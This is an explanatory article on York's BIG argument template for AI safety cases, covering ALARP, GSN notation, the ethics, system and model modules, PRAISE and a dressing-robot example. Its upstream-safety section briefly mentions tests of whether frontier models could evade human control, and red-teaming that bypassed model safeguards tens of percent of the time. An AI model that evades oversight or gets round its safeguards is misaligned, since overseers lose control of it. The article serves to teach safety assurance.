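# The BIG argument for AI safety cases: building and judging a balanced, integrated and grounded case

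## What a safety case is, and why York proposed a new one for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must have one, and suppliers of military equipment write them for the Ministry of Defence. The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument is a template for safety cases about systems that contain AI, such as a small neural network that looks for wildfires in satellite images or a large language model that a hospital wants to use. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) combine four arguments that different specialists usually make separately: about the ethics of using the system, about the whole system in operation, about AI models trained for one purpose, and about general-purpose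 models.

The seven authors are Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Philippa Ryan, Yan Jia, Mark Sujan and John McDermid. They work at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that pays for safety research. The partnership funded the paper together with a doctoral training centre in safe AI, which receives money from the state funder UK Research and Innovation. Habli and colleagues posted the first version on 12 March 2025 and revised it on 25 and 31 March; the third version is the one to cite. When the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) announced the paper, Habli called it an "actionable position paper". He said it responds to a growing number of questions about systems that incorporate a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

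### The definition and where it came from

Most writers cite the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, the safety requirements that the UK Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts. The 2023 issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Habli and colleagues quote wording they attribute to the 2017 issue, in which the argument is "intended to justify" that the system is "acceptably safe". The absence of "acceptably" from the 2023 wording makes little difference, because the ministry defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. The change of verb matters more, because an argument intended to justify a claim may fail to do so, whereas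 the 2023 wording requires it to succeed. Both versions tie the claim to one application and one environment, which is the difficult part for AI.

Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. This simplifies the history a little, since the fire initially led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a new nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclear sites hold their licences under a later Act, passed in 1965. The licences require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces this condition.

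Other industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own. An explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation and have it accepted before starting work, as the Oil & Gas Journal recounts in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The railways took up safety cases after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. Most recently, the owners and builders of high-rise housing took them up after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

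Safety cases came in with goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the required result, for instance that everyone aboard a platform can survive a fire and get off. The operator chooses the means and uses the safety case to show that they will work. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies the means, such as a fire wall of a given thickness or a set number of lifeboats, and inspectors check that they are there. The reasoning behind goal-setting is that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Paterson notes in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 there were calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore approach with something closer to the British one.

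There is a price. The party that wants to operate the system also writes the argument for letting it operate, so a great deal depends on whether the regulator has the skill to find the hole in it. (Critics also point out that nobody has solid evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and the review of a fatal Nimrod aircraft loss in 2006 drew attention to how easily they decay into paperwork.)

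### Hazard, risk and a wet staircase

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, uses water on a staircase to explain its basic terms to new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Suppose rain blows in through a shop door and wets the stairs. The water is a hazard, something that can cause harm. The risk combines the likelihood that somebody slips with how badly the fall would hurt them.

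The shopkeeper can put a canopy over the door to keep the water out. If that isn't possible, the next best option is grip strips on the treads, and after that a rota for mopping. The Ministry of Defence requires its suppliers to choose controls in roughly this order, with elimination first and procedures that rely on people much lower down. Even with these controls, a customer in a hurry may slip. That remaining chance of harm is the residual risk, and somebody with the authority to accept it has to decide whether to do so. Under the ministry's rules, a contractor's safety case supports the decision, but only the "accountable person" can make it.

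The test for that decision in Britain is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only where these are in "gross disproportion" to it.

ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let *C* be the cost of a measure and *B* the value of the harm it would prevent. The usual rule is to act if *B* is greater than *C*. The ALARP rule is to act unless *C* is greater than *kB*, where *k* is a number above 1 that grows with the size of the risk. Suppose the grip strips cost £3,000 and would prevent falls worth £2,000. Under the usual rule, the shopkeeper would leave them off. Under ALARP, the shopkeeper probably has to fit them, because £3,000 is more than £2,000 but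 not grossly more. These figures are invented, and so is *k*, since the Health and Safety Executive says there is no simple formula. It gives two extreme examples instead. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

ALARP allows some risk, but if a risk is too high, the operator must reduce it whatever the cost. In most cases nobody calculates whether the cost of reducing a risk is justified. Inspectors instead compare what they find with agreed good practice. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, the operator has to follow whatever relevant practice exists and then argue from first principles about whether to do more. Many AI projects start in this position.

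### Reading an argument in GSN

The safety argument for an aircraft runs to volumes, and readers lose track of which test report supports which claim. Researchers at York therefore devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram, in the early 1990s. They drew partly on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who studied how arguments work. GSN's reference manual is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

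Here is an argument in three lines. The staircase is acceptably safe for customers. To show this, take each hazard in turn. Rainwater does not make the treads slippery, because a test found that they grip as well wet as dry. In GSN it comes apart like this:

| Element | Shape | Staircase example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The staircase is acceptably safe for customers |
| Context of that claim | Rounded box | A shop with about 300 adult customers a day |
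| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argue over each identified hazard |
| Context of the strategy | Rounded box | The hazard list: rainwater, loose carpet, poor light |
| Goal (a supporting claim) | Rectangle | The treads grip as well wet as dry |
| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | Report of the slip test on wet treads |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run sideways to the context. The carpet and the light each need a supporting claim as well. A hollow diamond under a claim's rectangle shows that nobody has argued for that claim yet.

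The diagram makes it easier to see which parts of the argument to question, such as whether the hazard list is complete or whether the tester used enough water. The context boxes deserve as much attention as the claims. If the staircase were in a primary school and every other box stayed the same, the same slip test would support much less. The Safety-Critical Systems Club is right to say explicitly that GSN cannot make an argument true, since a diagram that rests on a worthless test looks exactly like one that rests on a good test.

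York's templates use a few more marks. Words in curly brackets, such as {AI System}, are blanks for the writer to fill in. A small black square is an assurance claim point, which links to a separate argument for trusting that step (for example, why the hazard list should be considered complete). A folder is a module, a self-contained piece of argument that other pieces can refer to. On the lines between modules, a solid ball means there may be several of what follows, a hollow ball means it is optional, and a solid diamond means the writer must choose among the alternatives that follow.

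### Upstream and downstream

Developers build general-purpose AI models with no particular final system in mind. One language model may draft emails for an insurer and summarise notes for a clinic. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) named the two kinds of safety work that have developed as a result, one on the model and the other on the final system. All three later co-wrote the BIG paper.

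Downstream safety is the older field, dated to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Downstream engineers start with a system in its setting and a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They trace the human and technical failures that could cause it, down to a sticking valve or a broken resistor. Then they change the design, often by adding backups of a different kind, so that no single failure can cause the hazard. The safety measures depend largely on the setting. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use on them. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are mainly maintenance staff, who above all need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they go near it.

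Upstream safety is work on a model's capabilities before anyone has decided how the model will be used. Developers of frontier models ask whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or whether it could evade human control. They check with test tasks and red-teaming, where experts try to make the model misbehave, and they respond with more training or with filters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have recently become prominent here too, in developers' policies and in international research agendas.

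The two groups work to very different standards. A downstream engineer may have to keep unsafe failures to no more than one per million operations or hours of use. In the upstream evaluations that McDermid and colleagues looked at, attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They say this seems very far from acceptable, but add that how much it matters depends on what the model is used for, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

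An engineer can't do the downstream analysis for a language model once, in advance, for every possible use, because nobody can list all the uses. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard allows something similar for what it calls a "safety element out of context", but this is difficult even for a component with only a handful of possible layouts. One of the three authors had advised on such a case, for a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use the motors only at the back, and covering all the variants was harder than analysing one finished design.

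However, upstream researchers have a good reason to ignore the setting. If a model can walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it hardly matters which product contains it. Habli and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a capability resembles what safety engineers call a particular risk. The standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines all at once.

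The problem arises in between, for example when a hospital builds a general-purpose model into a tool for advising on drug doses. The developer's safety case, if there is one, will probably be about weapons and cyberattacks. The hospital's engineers can analyse doses, but they did not train the model and have little idea how it might fail. Defence buyers face a milder form of this problem. In its guidance on applying the standard, the Ministry of Defence notes that a supplier can identify some hazards alone, such as hands trapped in a winch, but that others depend on how the buyer will use the product, and for those the supplier relies on the contract's description of that use. Machine learning makes the problem worse, even for a model with a single job. The ministry normally expects to trace each safety requirement through to the software, but it concedes that this might not be possible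 with machine learning. The supplier must then give another argument that the system meets the requirement.

Habli and colleagues found the literature fragmented, with close studies of narrow technical problems and separate arguments about catastrophic capabilities. They asked "how does the whole safety argument come together?" McDermid and colleagues had already outlined an answer in four parts, and the BIG paper develops it, using methods that York had published for three of them. The authors therefore know their components well, but they are also recommending their own tools, largely in a notation from their own university. That is a reason to treat the "world-first" claim in the headline of the centre's announcement with some care. Habli was more cautious in the announcement itself and called the BIG argument a first step.

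## Laying out the argument: three requirements and four modules

A team using the template must first decide what its case has to contain. Habli and colleagues require the case as a whole to be balanced, integrated and grounded, the three requirements that give the BIG argument its name. They divide the work of writing the case into four modules.

### Balanced, integrated, grounded

*Balanced* means that the case argues for safety alongside other ethical values, such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy. These values need not get equal weight. Habli and colleagues treat protection from harm as one principle among several, expect trade-offs between them, and object only to safety that comes "unjustifiably" at the expense of the rest. A care home, for instance, could probably prevent some falls by filming residents in their bedrooms. A balanced case for the cameras would have to argue that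 preventing those falls justifies the loss of privacy, and the home would have to discuss this with the residents or their representatives. This goes further than the ALARP test, because the home also has to weigh the risk against things that have no price.

*Integrated* means that claims at one level of the case refine and constrain claims at another. The paper's example is a system trained by reinforcement learning (learning through reward and penalty) to recommend treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Some sepsis patients need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but a patient whose pressure is already high should not get one unnecessarily. That clinical claim leads to a technical one, that the developers penalised the model in training for such recommendations. If tests show that the model still makes them, the clinical argument has to change, perhaps by adding a pharmacist's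 check. Social facts also constrain the argument. A claim that nurses will overrule bad advice is weak on a ward where they don't feel able to disagree with the computer.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* uses "grounded" to mean more than "backed by evidence". It calls for work on AI models to be tied to the established norms of safety engineering. Under these norms, engineers derive safety requirements from hazards and choose controls according to risk, and their organisations maintain a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of blame. The short definition on the University of York's guidance page, *The BIG Argument*, refers to these norms and practices and does not mention evidence.

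Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on a million images and it gets 99% of them right. That is a lot of evidence, but it is not yet grounded, because nobody has connected the 10,000 errors to a hazard. Those images might show distant figures on the far pavement or children stepping out between parked cars.

One of the norms is sensitivity to context, which the definition of a safety case already requires. Habli and colleagues describe tests on a set of image classifiers in which which model performed best depended on how hazy the pictures were, so a ranking made in clear conditions would have misled anyone choosing a model for fog.

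The other principle is proportion. Controls should match the risk, and the argument and evidence should become more detailed as a system becomes more critical, novel or uncertain. A model that sorts applications for hospital parking permits needs a much less detailed case than one that advises on drug doses. The principle is sensible, but it includes no scale for deciding how much detail is enough. Almost every new AI system is novel and uncertain to some degree, and two competent teams could disagree widely about how much evidence it needs.

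### The top diagram

The BIG argument divides the whole case into four modules. At the top is the AI Ethics Argument, which covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks, and for which York has a pattern called PRAISE. Below it, the AI System Safety Argument draws on York's SACE method and covers the system in its setting, including the people who work with it. The system can be a procedure, such as drug discovery, as well as a machine. At the bottom are two modules for AI models. The Purpose-specific AI Model Safety Argument follows York's AMLAS method and covers models that developers train and test for one job. The General-Purpose AI Model Safety Argument covers models such as large language models, and its pattern adapts other researchers' work on frontier AI.

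"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" puts ethics at the top of the safety case on the grounds that safety is itself an ethical obligation and that somebody has to decide openly on the trade-offs with other values. The conclusion about safety is one level down, in the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life".

Three sets of links join the folders, and each leaves a decision to the writer:

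| Link | Symbol | What the writer decides |
|---|---|---|
| From the ethics argument to system arguments | Solid ball (multiplicity) | How many systems need an argument of their own, with a minimum of one |
| From a system argument to model arguments | Solid diamond (choice) with multiplicity | Which kinds of model the system contains, and how many of each |
| From a purpose-specific argument to a general-purpose one | Hollow ball (optionality) | Whether the purpose-specific model builds on a general-purpose model |

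The first link matters when one service depends on several systems. Habli and colleagues give the example of AI navigation for aviation, where a ground system and an airborne system might each need a safety argument within the same overall case.

The diamond represents a choice made separately for each model, though it is easy to misread as a choice between two kinds of system. The BIG paper allows "one or more" model arguments under each system, so a car with a purpose-trained pedestrian detector and a voice assistant built on a language model would have a module of each kind. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) acknowledged that people had confused choice with option, and the current rules are more explicit. A diamond labelled "1 of 3" means the writer must pick one of three branches. If the diamond has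 no label, the writer may pick one or more.

According to the notation's manual, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), an arrow from one module to another means only that something in the second supports at least one claim or reasoning step in the first. The reader has to open both modules to find out which one. A writer who links two particular claims across modules makes a stronger commitment, because that link also means that the claims' contexts are consistent. For example, if the model's developers argued that a detector works in daylight, that argument cannot support a claim about a car that also drives at night, but the top diagram would not show the mismatch.

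Two modules may support each other on different points, but the manual forbids circular support. Suppose a hospital argues that a doctor's quick glance at each recommendation is enough because the model rarely makes mistakes, while the model's developers argue that its error rate is tolerable because a doctor checks everything. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but each relies on the other, so neither is supported. The integrated requirement makes this mistake more likely because it encourages the two teams to adjust their claims to each other. They can exchange requirements as often as they like, as long as no claim in the finished case ends up supporting itself.

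York's diagram is a template, so its modules are both "undeveloped" and "uninstantiated". A hollow diamond marks them as undeveloped. Uninstantiated means they are still abstract and need real names and details. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the symbol for this as a small triangle at the bottom of the element. A team that replaces {AI System} with "wildfire alert system" has instantiated the claim, but the claim stays undeveloped until the team supports it with an argument.

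Before delivering the case, the team normally has to fill every blank and settle every ball and choice diamond. A claim may remain undeveloped, in which case the hollow diamond shows the reader an admitted gap. (Strictly speaking, the manual would call the BIG argument a pattern. It keeps the word "template" for an argument that needs no further development and repeats many times, with the details in a table.)

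### Choosing the modules

Every case has an ethics module and at least one system module. Habli and colleagues place each AI model according to its intended use, which may be general or specific. However, they define a general-purpose model by its origin, as one that somebody created without explicitly considering the final system. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ when a company gives a general-purpose model a single job, as the makers of many AI products now do.

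Here is how the choice might work out for three invented products, one of them in two versions:

| Product | Purpose-specific module | General-purpose module | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Yes | No | No |
| Clinical assistant, fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical assistant, with retrieval | Yes, covering the retrieval | Yes | Yes |
| Public chatbot | No | Yes | No |

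A carmaker trains a neural network from scratch to find pedestrians in camera images. The network does only this task, so the team uses the purpose-specific module and deletes the general-purpose folder. The system module covers the rest of the car, including the brakes, the other sensors and what the car does when the detector fails. The ethics module is still needed, because a detector that misses wheelchair users more often than other people shifts risk onto them. The choice of modules would change if the carmaker replaced the network with a vision language model, which applies language-model technology to images. Developers are already working on such models for self-driving cars.

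**The clinical assistant.** A hospital wants a language model to answer doctors' questions about treatment. It could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, for example on clinical questions and answers. The hospital then needs a purpose-specific module for the extra training and a general-purpose module for the original model, with the optional link between them.

The other way is retrieval-augmented generation. The model is unchanged, but software searches the hospital's guidelines for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Habli and colleagues say that a team "could" justify retrieval in the purpose-specific module. This is a slightly awkward fit, since that module is largely about training and the team may not have done any. Most of the module's questions still have a counterpart, though. The team asks whether the guidelines, rather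 than the training data, are complete and up to date, and whether the search finds the right ones. A team could also reasonably treat retrieval as part of the system's design and argue for it one level up. Where the argument appears matters less than including it and linking it to the claims that depend on it.

In both versions, the hospital needs the general-purpose module even though another company trained the model. Language models tend to produce false statements that sound plausible, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* calls this an open challenge for safety-critical uses. Even if the search finds the right guideline, the model can misstate the dose.

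When a company puts a general-purpose chatbot on a website for anyone to use, the safety case doesn't need the purpose-specific module, because the chatbot has no single purpose. The case still needs the system module. Besides the model, the chatbot has filters, user accounts and people who respond to reports of misuse, and the system module is the place to argue that they work.

Habli and colleagues go further and argue that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Even if a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, they say, that person would also need hostile intentions and access to the necessary resources. This is true, but it doesn't help the chatbot's operator much. Unlike the hospital, which can restrict its assistant to doctors, the operator has to assume that some users are hostile and that a few have the resources. Because the context provides so little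 protection, the general-purpose module has to supply much more of the safety argument.

Many products fall between the clinical assistant and the chatbot. A bank might give a general-purpose model a page of instructions and use it to answer customers' questions about loans, without any training or retrieval. The product has one purpose, but Habli and colleagues set no threshold for how much adaptation makes a model purpose-specific. A practical test is whether the system argument depends on the model doing one particular task well. If it does, the purpose-specific module is the natural place to argue that the model does that task well.

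One general-purpose model may do two jobs in the same system, such as suggesting a dose and then checking it. Each job can have its own purpose-specific module, with both linked to a single general-purpose module. Sharing that module saves work and also shows the reader that the check is not independent, because a weakness in the model could both produce a wrong dose and cause the check to miss it.

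Leaving out each module causes a different problem. Without the ethics argument, a team can show that the total risk is low and never notice that one group bears most of it. Without the system argument, the model may meet its targets although nobody has shown that the targets address the hazards. The developers also can't claim credit for protection outside the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* describes a drone in which a monitor stops an AI stabiliser from sending sudden large changes of direction to the propellers. The monitor may let the team prove less about the AI, but only if a system argument explains why. Without a model argument, the system argument relies on a component that nobody has shown to meet its targets.

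The general-purpose module is the easiest to omit by mistake. The hollow ball makes its link to the purpose-specific module optional, because some purpose-specific models do not build on a general-purpose one. A hurried team could take "optional" to mean that it may skip the module even when its model does build on one. The finished diagram would not show the omission, because the team removes the template's symbols before delivery and nothing marks where a deleted folder was. GSN has an element for recording a justification, an oval marked with a J, and a team that deletes a module should use it to record why, so that a reviewer can challenge the reason.

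## Writing the ethics argument

York's pattern for the ethics module is PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) set it out in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, using an imaginary robo-taxi service as the example.

The top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for a stated purpose and in a stated context. Porter and colleagues count a use as acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The word "reasonably" is important because anyone can object to anything. Under this test, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an objection counts if the objector would still make it while honestly looking for an arrangement that everyone else could accept too. For example, a landlord's objection to a tenant's care robot doesn't count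 if he would just rather have the flat empty, but an objection from a neighbour whose bedroom faces the robot's camera may well count.

Four principles from medical ethics support the claim: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. Justice comes directly under the top claim, and the other three principles support justice. Each of those three has its own module, which produces a table, or matrix.

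The benefits matrix lists every group that gains from the system, what the group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. The residual risk matrix covers the harms that remain after controls, including injury, invasion of privacy, discrimination, lost work and environmental damage. The autonomy matrix covers fewer people, mainly those close to the system while it runs. The team asks whether the system nudges or deceives them, whether they can give informed consent and whether they can physically stop it. The team also asks whether the system responds to what these people care about. A passenger alone in a robo-taxi at night, for example, might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.

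Transparency supports all the other modules. It covers the decisions people made while building the system, such as why they chose a dataset, and how the system explains its outputs. Porter and colleagues take their standard for transparency from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that good communication is sufficient, true, relevant and clear.

Habli and colleagues place safety in every module, not only under non-maleficence. For example, a system that wears down people's ability to disagree with it reduces their autonomy and weakens any safety argument that relies on them to catch mistakes.

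### The justice module, claim by claim

The main claim, JG1, is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. An equitable distribution need not be equal, because the team has to allow for the disadvantages people start with. A blind passenger, for example, may have a claim to more help than a sighted one.

The team supports JG1 in two ways. First, it draws on the three modules below JG1, which separately conclude that the system provides benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly constrain anyone. Second, it puts the three matrices side by side to argue for JG2, which is worded almost the same as JG1 but concerns only how the system distributes its effects. A useless system that treated everyone the same would still fail JG1, because it would provide no benefits.

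Three more claims support JG2. To establish JG3, the team must eliminate what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls problematic role combinations. No group may bear risk for no benefit, or for a minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team can't remove such a combination by changing the system or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

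JG4 is the claim that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A system can benefit a group, and so satisfy JG3 for that group, while still leaving it further behind everyone else. Porter and colleagues imagine a robo-taxi service that suits most passengers but is hard for people with disabilities to use, or one that leaves poorer residents with a longer walk to affordable transport.

Under JG5, a mixed team of specialists and the people affected, or representatives they trust, must agree on whatever distribution remains at this stage. They use reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls used to derive principles of justice. The participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, their ethical principles and the technical, financial and legal facts, and they propose changes to the system. They have finished when everyone can endorse the result without further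 adjustments or unpalatable compromises. In the robo-taxi example, agreement might depend on retraining for human taxi drivers. It might also depend on the council promising to publish air-quality data and to reconsider the service if air pollution exceeds an agreed limit.

### The dressing robot and the plumber

Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethics argument with a robot that helps people dress at home. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe the robot in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. It has moving arms to handle the clothes, several cameras to follow the user's limbs, a voice interface and a touch screen, and it can work the lights and curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls. A remote support team can speak to the user and check on the robot.

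The table below merges the three matrices into one. Its entries are illustrative.

| Group | Benefit | Residual risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can dress without waiting for a carer | Bruises or a fall; a leak of intimate images | The robot may refuse an instruction |
| Carer | Less lifting | Fewer paid hours | Has to work around the robot's routine |
| Remote support staff | Paid work | Distressing scenes; blame for accidents they could not stop | Little control over when alerts arrive |
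| Visitors | None | The cameras film them without their knowledge | No chance to consent or refuse |

A real matrix would also give the likelihood and seriousness of each entry, with evidence. For bruises, the team might measure the robot's grip force in trials, then ask carers to record any marks they find once the robot is in use.

The visitors' row fails JG3. A plumber who comes to fix the boiler while the robot is running bears a risk to his privacy and gets no benefit in return. The user's consent to the cameras doesn't cover him. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) also note in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that a camera on a care robot immediately raises questions about the privacy of bystanders.

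It is better to remove the risk to visitors than to look for a benefit to fill the empty box. Some visitors may benefit from knowing that their friend is in good hands, but the plumber doesn't, and Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Nor is anyone likely to pay the plumber for the loss of privacy. To reduce the risk, the robot could cover its cameras except during dressing, process images without storing them and announce when it is filming. If it never films visitors, they are no longer risk-bearers and the box doesn't need filling.

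While its cameras are covered, the robot cannot check the user's face for signs of distress. The smart watch would still detect a fall, but it might miss a user who becomes confused in an armchair. The team therefore has a new hazard to analyse in the system module. It may decide to have the robot listen for distress during visits, but the microphones would then raise the same problem for the plumber as the cameras did.

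The other rows raise questions under JG4. Voice recognition may work badly for someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke, so a person who already has little control over their day would also have the least control over the robot. A large stop button might help. The carer's row is a reason to check whether the table leaves anyone out. The care provider needs a row, because if it uses the robot to cut the carer's hours, it gains and a low-paid worker loses.

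### Turning principles into rules

An engineer can't program a principle such as "respect the user's privacy" without first turning it into concrete requirements. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for doing this, and they call it a key challenge for the ethics argument. Porter and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this complaint by Munn, who finds AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They reply that PRAISE explains its contested terms and has a place for arguing about trade-offs. The reply is fair, but it doesn't give the engineer a specification.

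The approach that Habli and colleagues suggest comes from Townsend and colleagues, who derive rules from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. The process has five stages:

1. Identify the principles that matter for this system in this setting.
2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle, match it to something the robot can do, and write a first set of rules. Consent can stand in for autonomy, for instance, and the robot can obtain it by voice.
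3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders what concerns each rule raises.
4. Look for conflicts between those concerns and decide which matters more in this setting.
5. Add exceptions to the rule, assess their effects, and return to the third stage with the new version.

The team stops when another round would add no confidence.

Townsend and colleagues start with a simple rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. However, the user may be undressed, so the team adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The team then takes the new rule back to the third stage and considers that a refusal could badly upset some users. It adds a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed.

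The second exception is debatable because it exposes an undressed, distressed person to the street and relies on the robot to recognise distress from a voice or a face. Townsend and colleagues mention a gentler possibility, which is that the robot can safely open the curtains at night if the lights are off. Since the robot controls the lights, it could offer to turn them off. The example is useful partly because many people would have a view on when the robot should open the curtains, whereas few would object to a general principle like "balance privacy and autonomy".

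Exceptions to exceptions also cause problems in logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) traces an inconsistency to earlier work that treated "unless" as "or". Let *p* mean that the curtains open, *q* that the user is undressed and *r* that the user is highly distressed. A rule with two exceptions could then be written as either "*p* or *q* or *r*" or "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". If the robot keeps the curtains closed for a user who is undressed but calm, the first formula is true and the second is false, so the first allows what the second forbids. To fix this, the paper writes the rule as a chain in which each exception has its own action.

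Calinescu and colleagues use software to find conflicts between rules. One of their rules for a home-care robot temporarily bans calls to the emergency services if a user has fallen and does not want help. Another requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. They found that the ban could block the fire call, and they suggest shortening it to one minute to leave time for the call. An exception for fires would also work, without cutting short the user's refusal. Calinescu and colleagues consider halting development a valid outcome if no combination of rules and capabilities is workable.

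*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reuses the elicitation process to obtain rules that a system can enforce while it runs. It describes the finished set as conflict-free, meaning that no two rules require incompatible actions at the same time. The people who wrote the rules may still disagree with each other, and a system following a consistent set can still open the curtains on somebody who would have wanted them shut on a calmer day.

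### Can benefits buy off danger?

A safety engineer may suspect that a "balanced" case, which argues for safety alongside other values, lets a company accept injuries in exchange for convenience. JG1 offers some protection because it covers only the distribution of tolerable residual risk. The team has to show that a risk is tolerable before it asks whether the distribution is fair. If the dressing robot broke the wrist of one user in fifty, the risk would be intolerable, and the team should not consider how much the other forty-nine liked the robot.

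Benefits can also enter at the earlier step, which weakens the protection. The non-maleficence module rules out only *unjustified* harm. Porter and colleagues say that exposing people to a risk may be justifiable because the risk is small and improbable, because those who bear it benefit, or because the benefits are "overriding" in the context. A benefit can therefore help make a risk tolerable and then count again when the team judges the distribution. Porter and colleagues also leave open what the thresholds for tolerable risk should be.

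This is reasonable for the paper's example of urgent medical treatment. A patient with a burst appendix accepts risks that would be unacceptable for a haircut, and the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. This is much harder to defend when the benefit goes to someone else. JG3 helps a little by ruling out cases where a group bears only risk, but it allows compensation for a group whose benefit is minimal. Compensation may be fair for a carer who loses paid hours, but it doesn't make the robot's grip on a user's arm any safer.

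A team can deal with most of this by setting a maximum risk of serious injury for each group before it starts the benefits matrix, and by recording the reason for any later change. Britain's ALARP test already has such a limit. Below its limit, the team can weigh benefits freely. PRAISE doesn't require a limit, so a reviewer who finds none should ask how the team decided what risk was tolerable.

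### Who has to agree

PRAISE has been tried on at least one real product. Kaas, Porter and colleagues applied it in *Ethics in conversation* (2023) to Dora, an automated system that phones NHS patients, most often after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. In one review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment. The team worked through the argument in four workshops.

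The most useful finding concerned the clinicians. Dora may save them from repetitive calls, but it may also leave them with only the difficult patients and deprive trainees of practice. Individual clinicians generally can't refuse to use it, because their hospital decides, yet they could be blamed for its mistakes. Kaas and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. They found that earlier work had considered the risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more extensively than those to clinicians. Their suggestions included clearer rules on responsibility and, for patients, the choice of a human caller.

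This counts in favour of the method, since a conventional safety analysis could easily have missed the clinicians. It also shows a gap in the pattern, which can be used to show that a clinician may be blamed unfairly but has no module for settling who is responsible. Porter and colleagues left responsibility out of PRAISE because of its complexity and expected a separate argument to cover it.

The verdict on Dora was also provisional. Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a problematic role combination, but only by assuming that the limits on autonomy were not "undue". It remained an open question what would make them undue in a health service where clinicians already follow many procedures they did not choose.

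The workshop team came from York and from Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Kaas and colleagues planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. Their absence is understandable in a first trial, but a finished case could not rely on this workshop, because JG5 requires the agreement of the people affected or of representatives they trust. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still gives Dora as its only example of the method in use.

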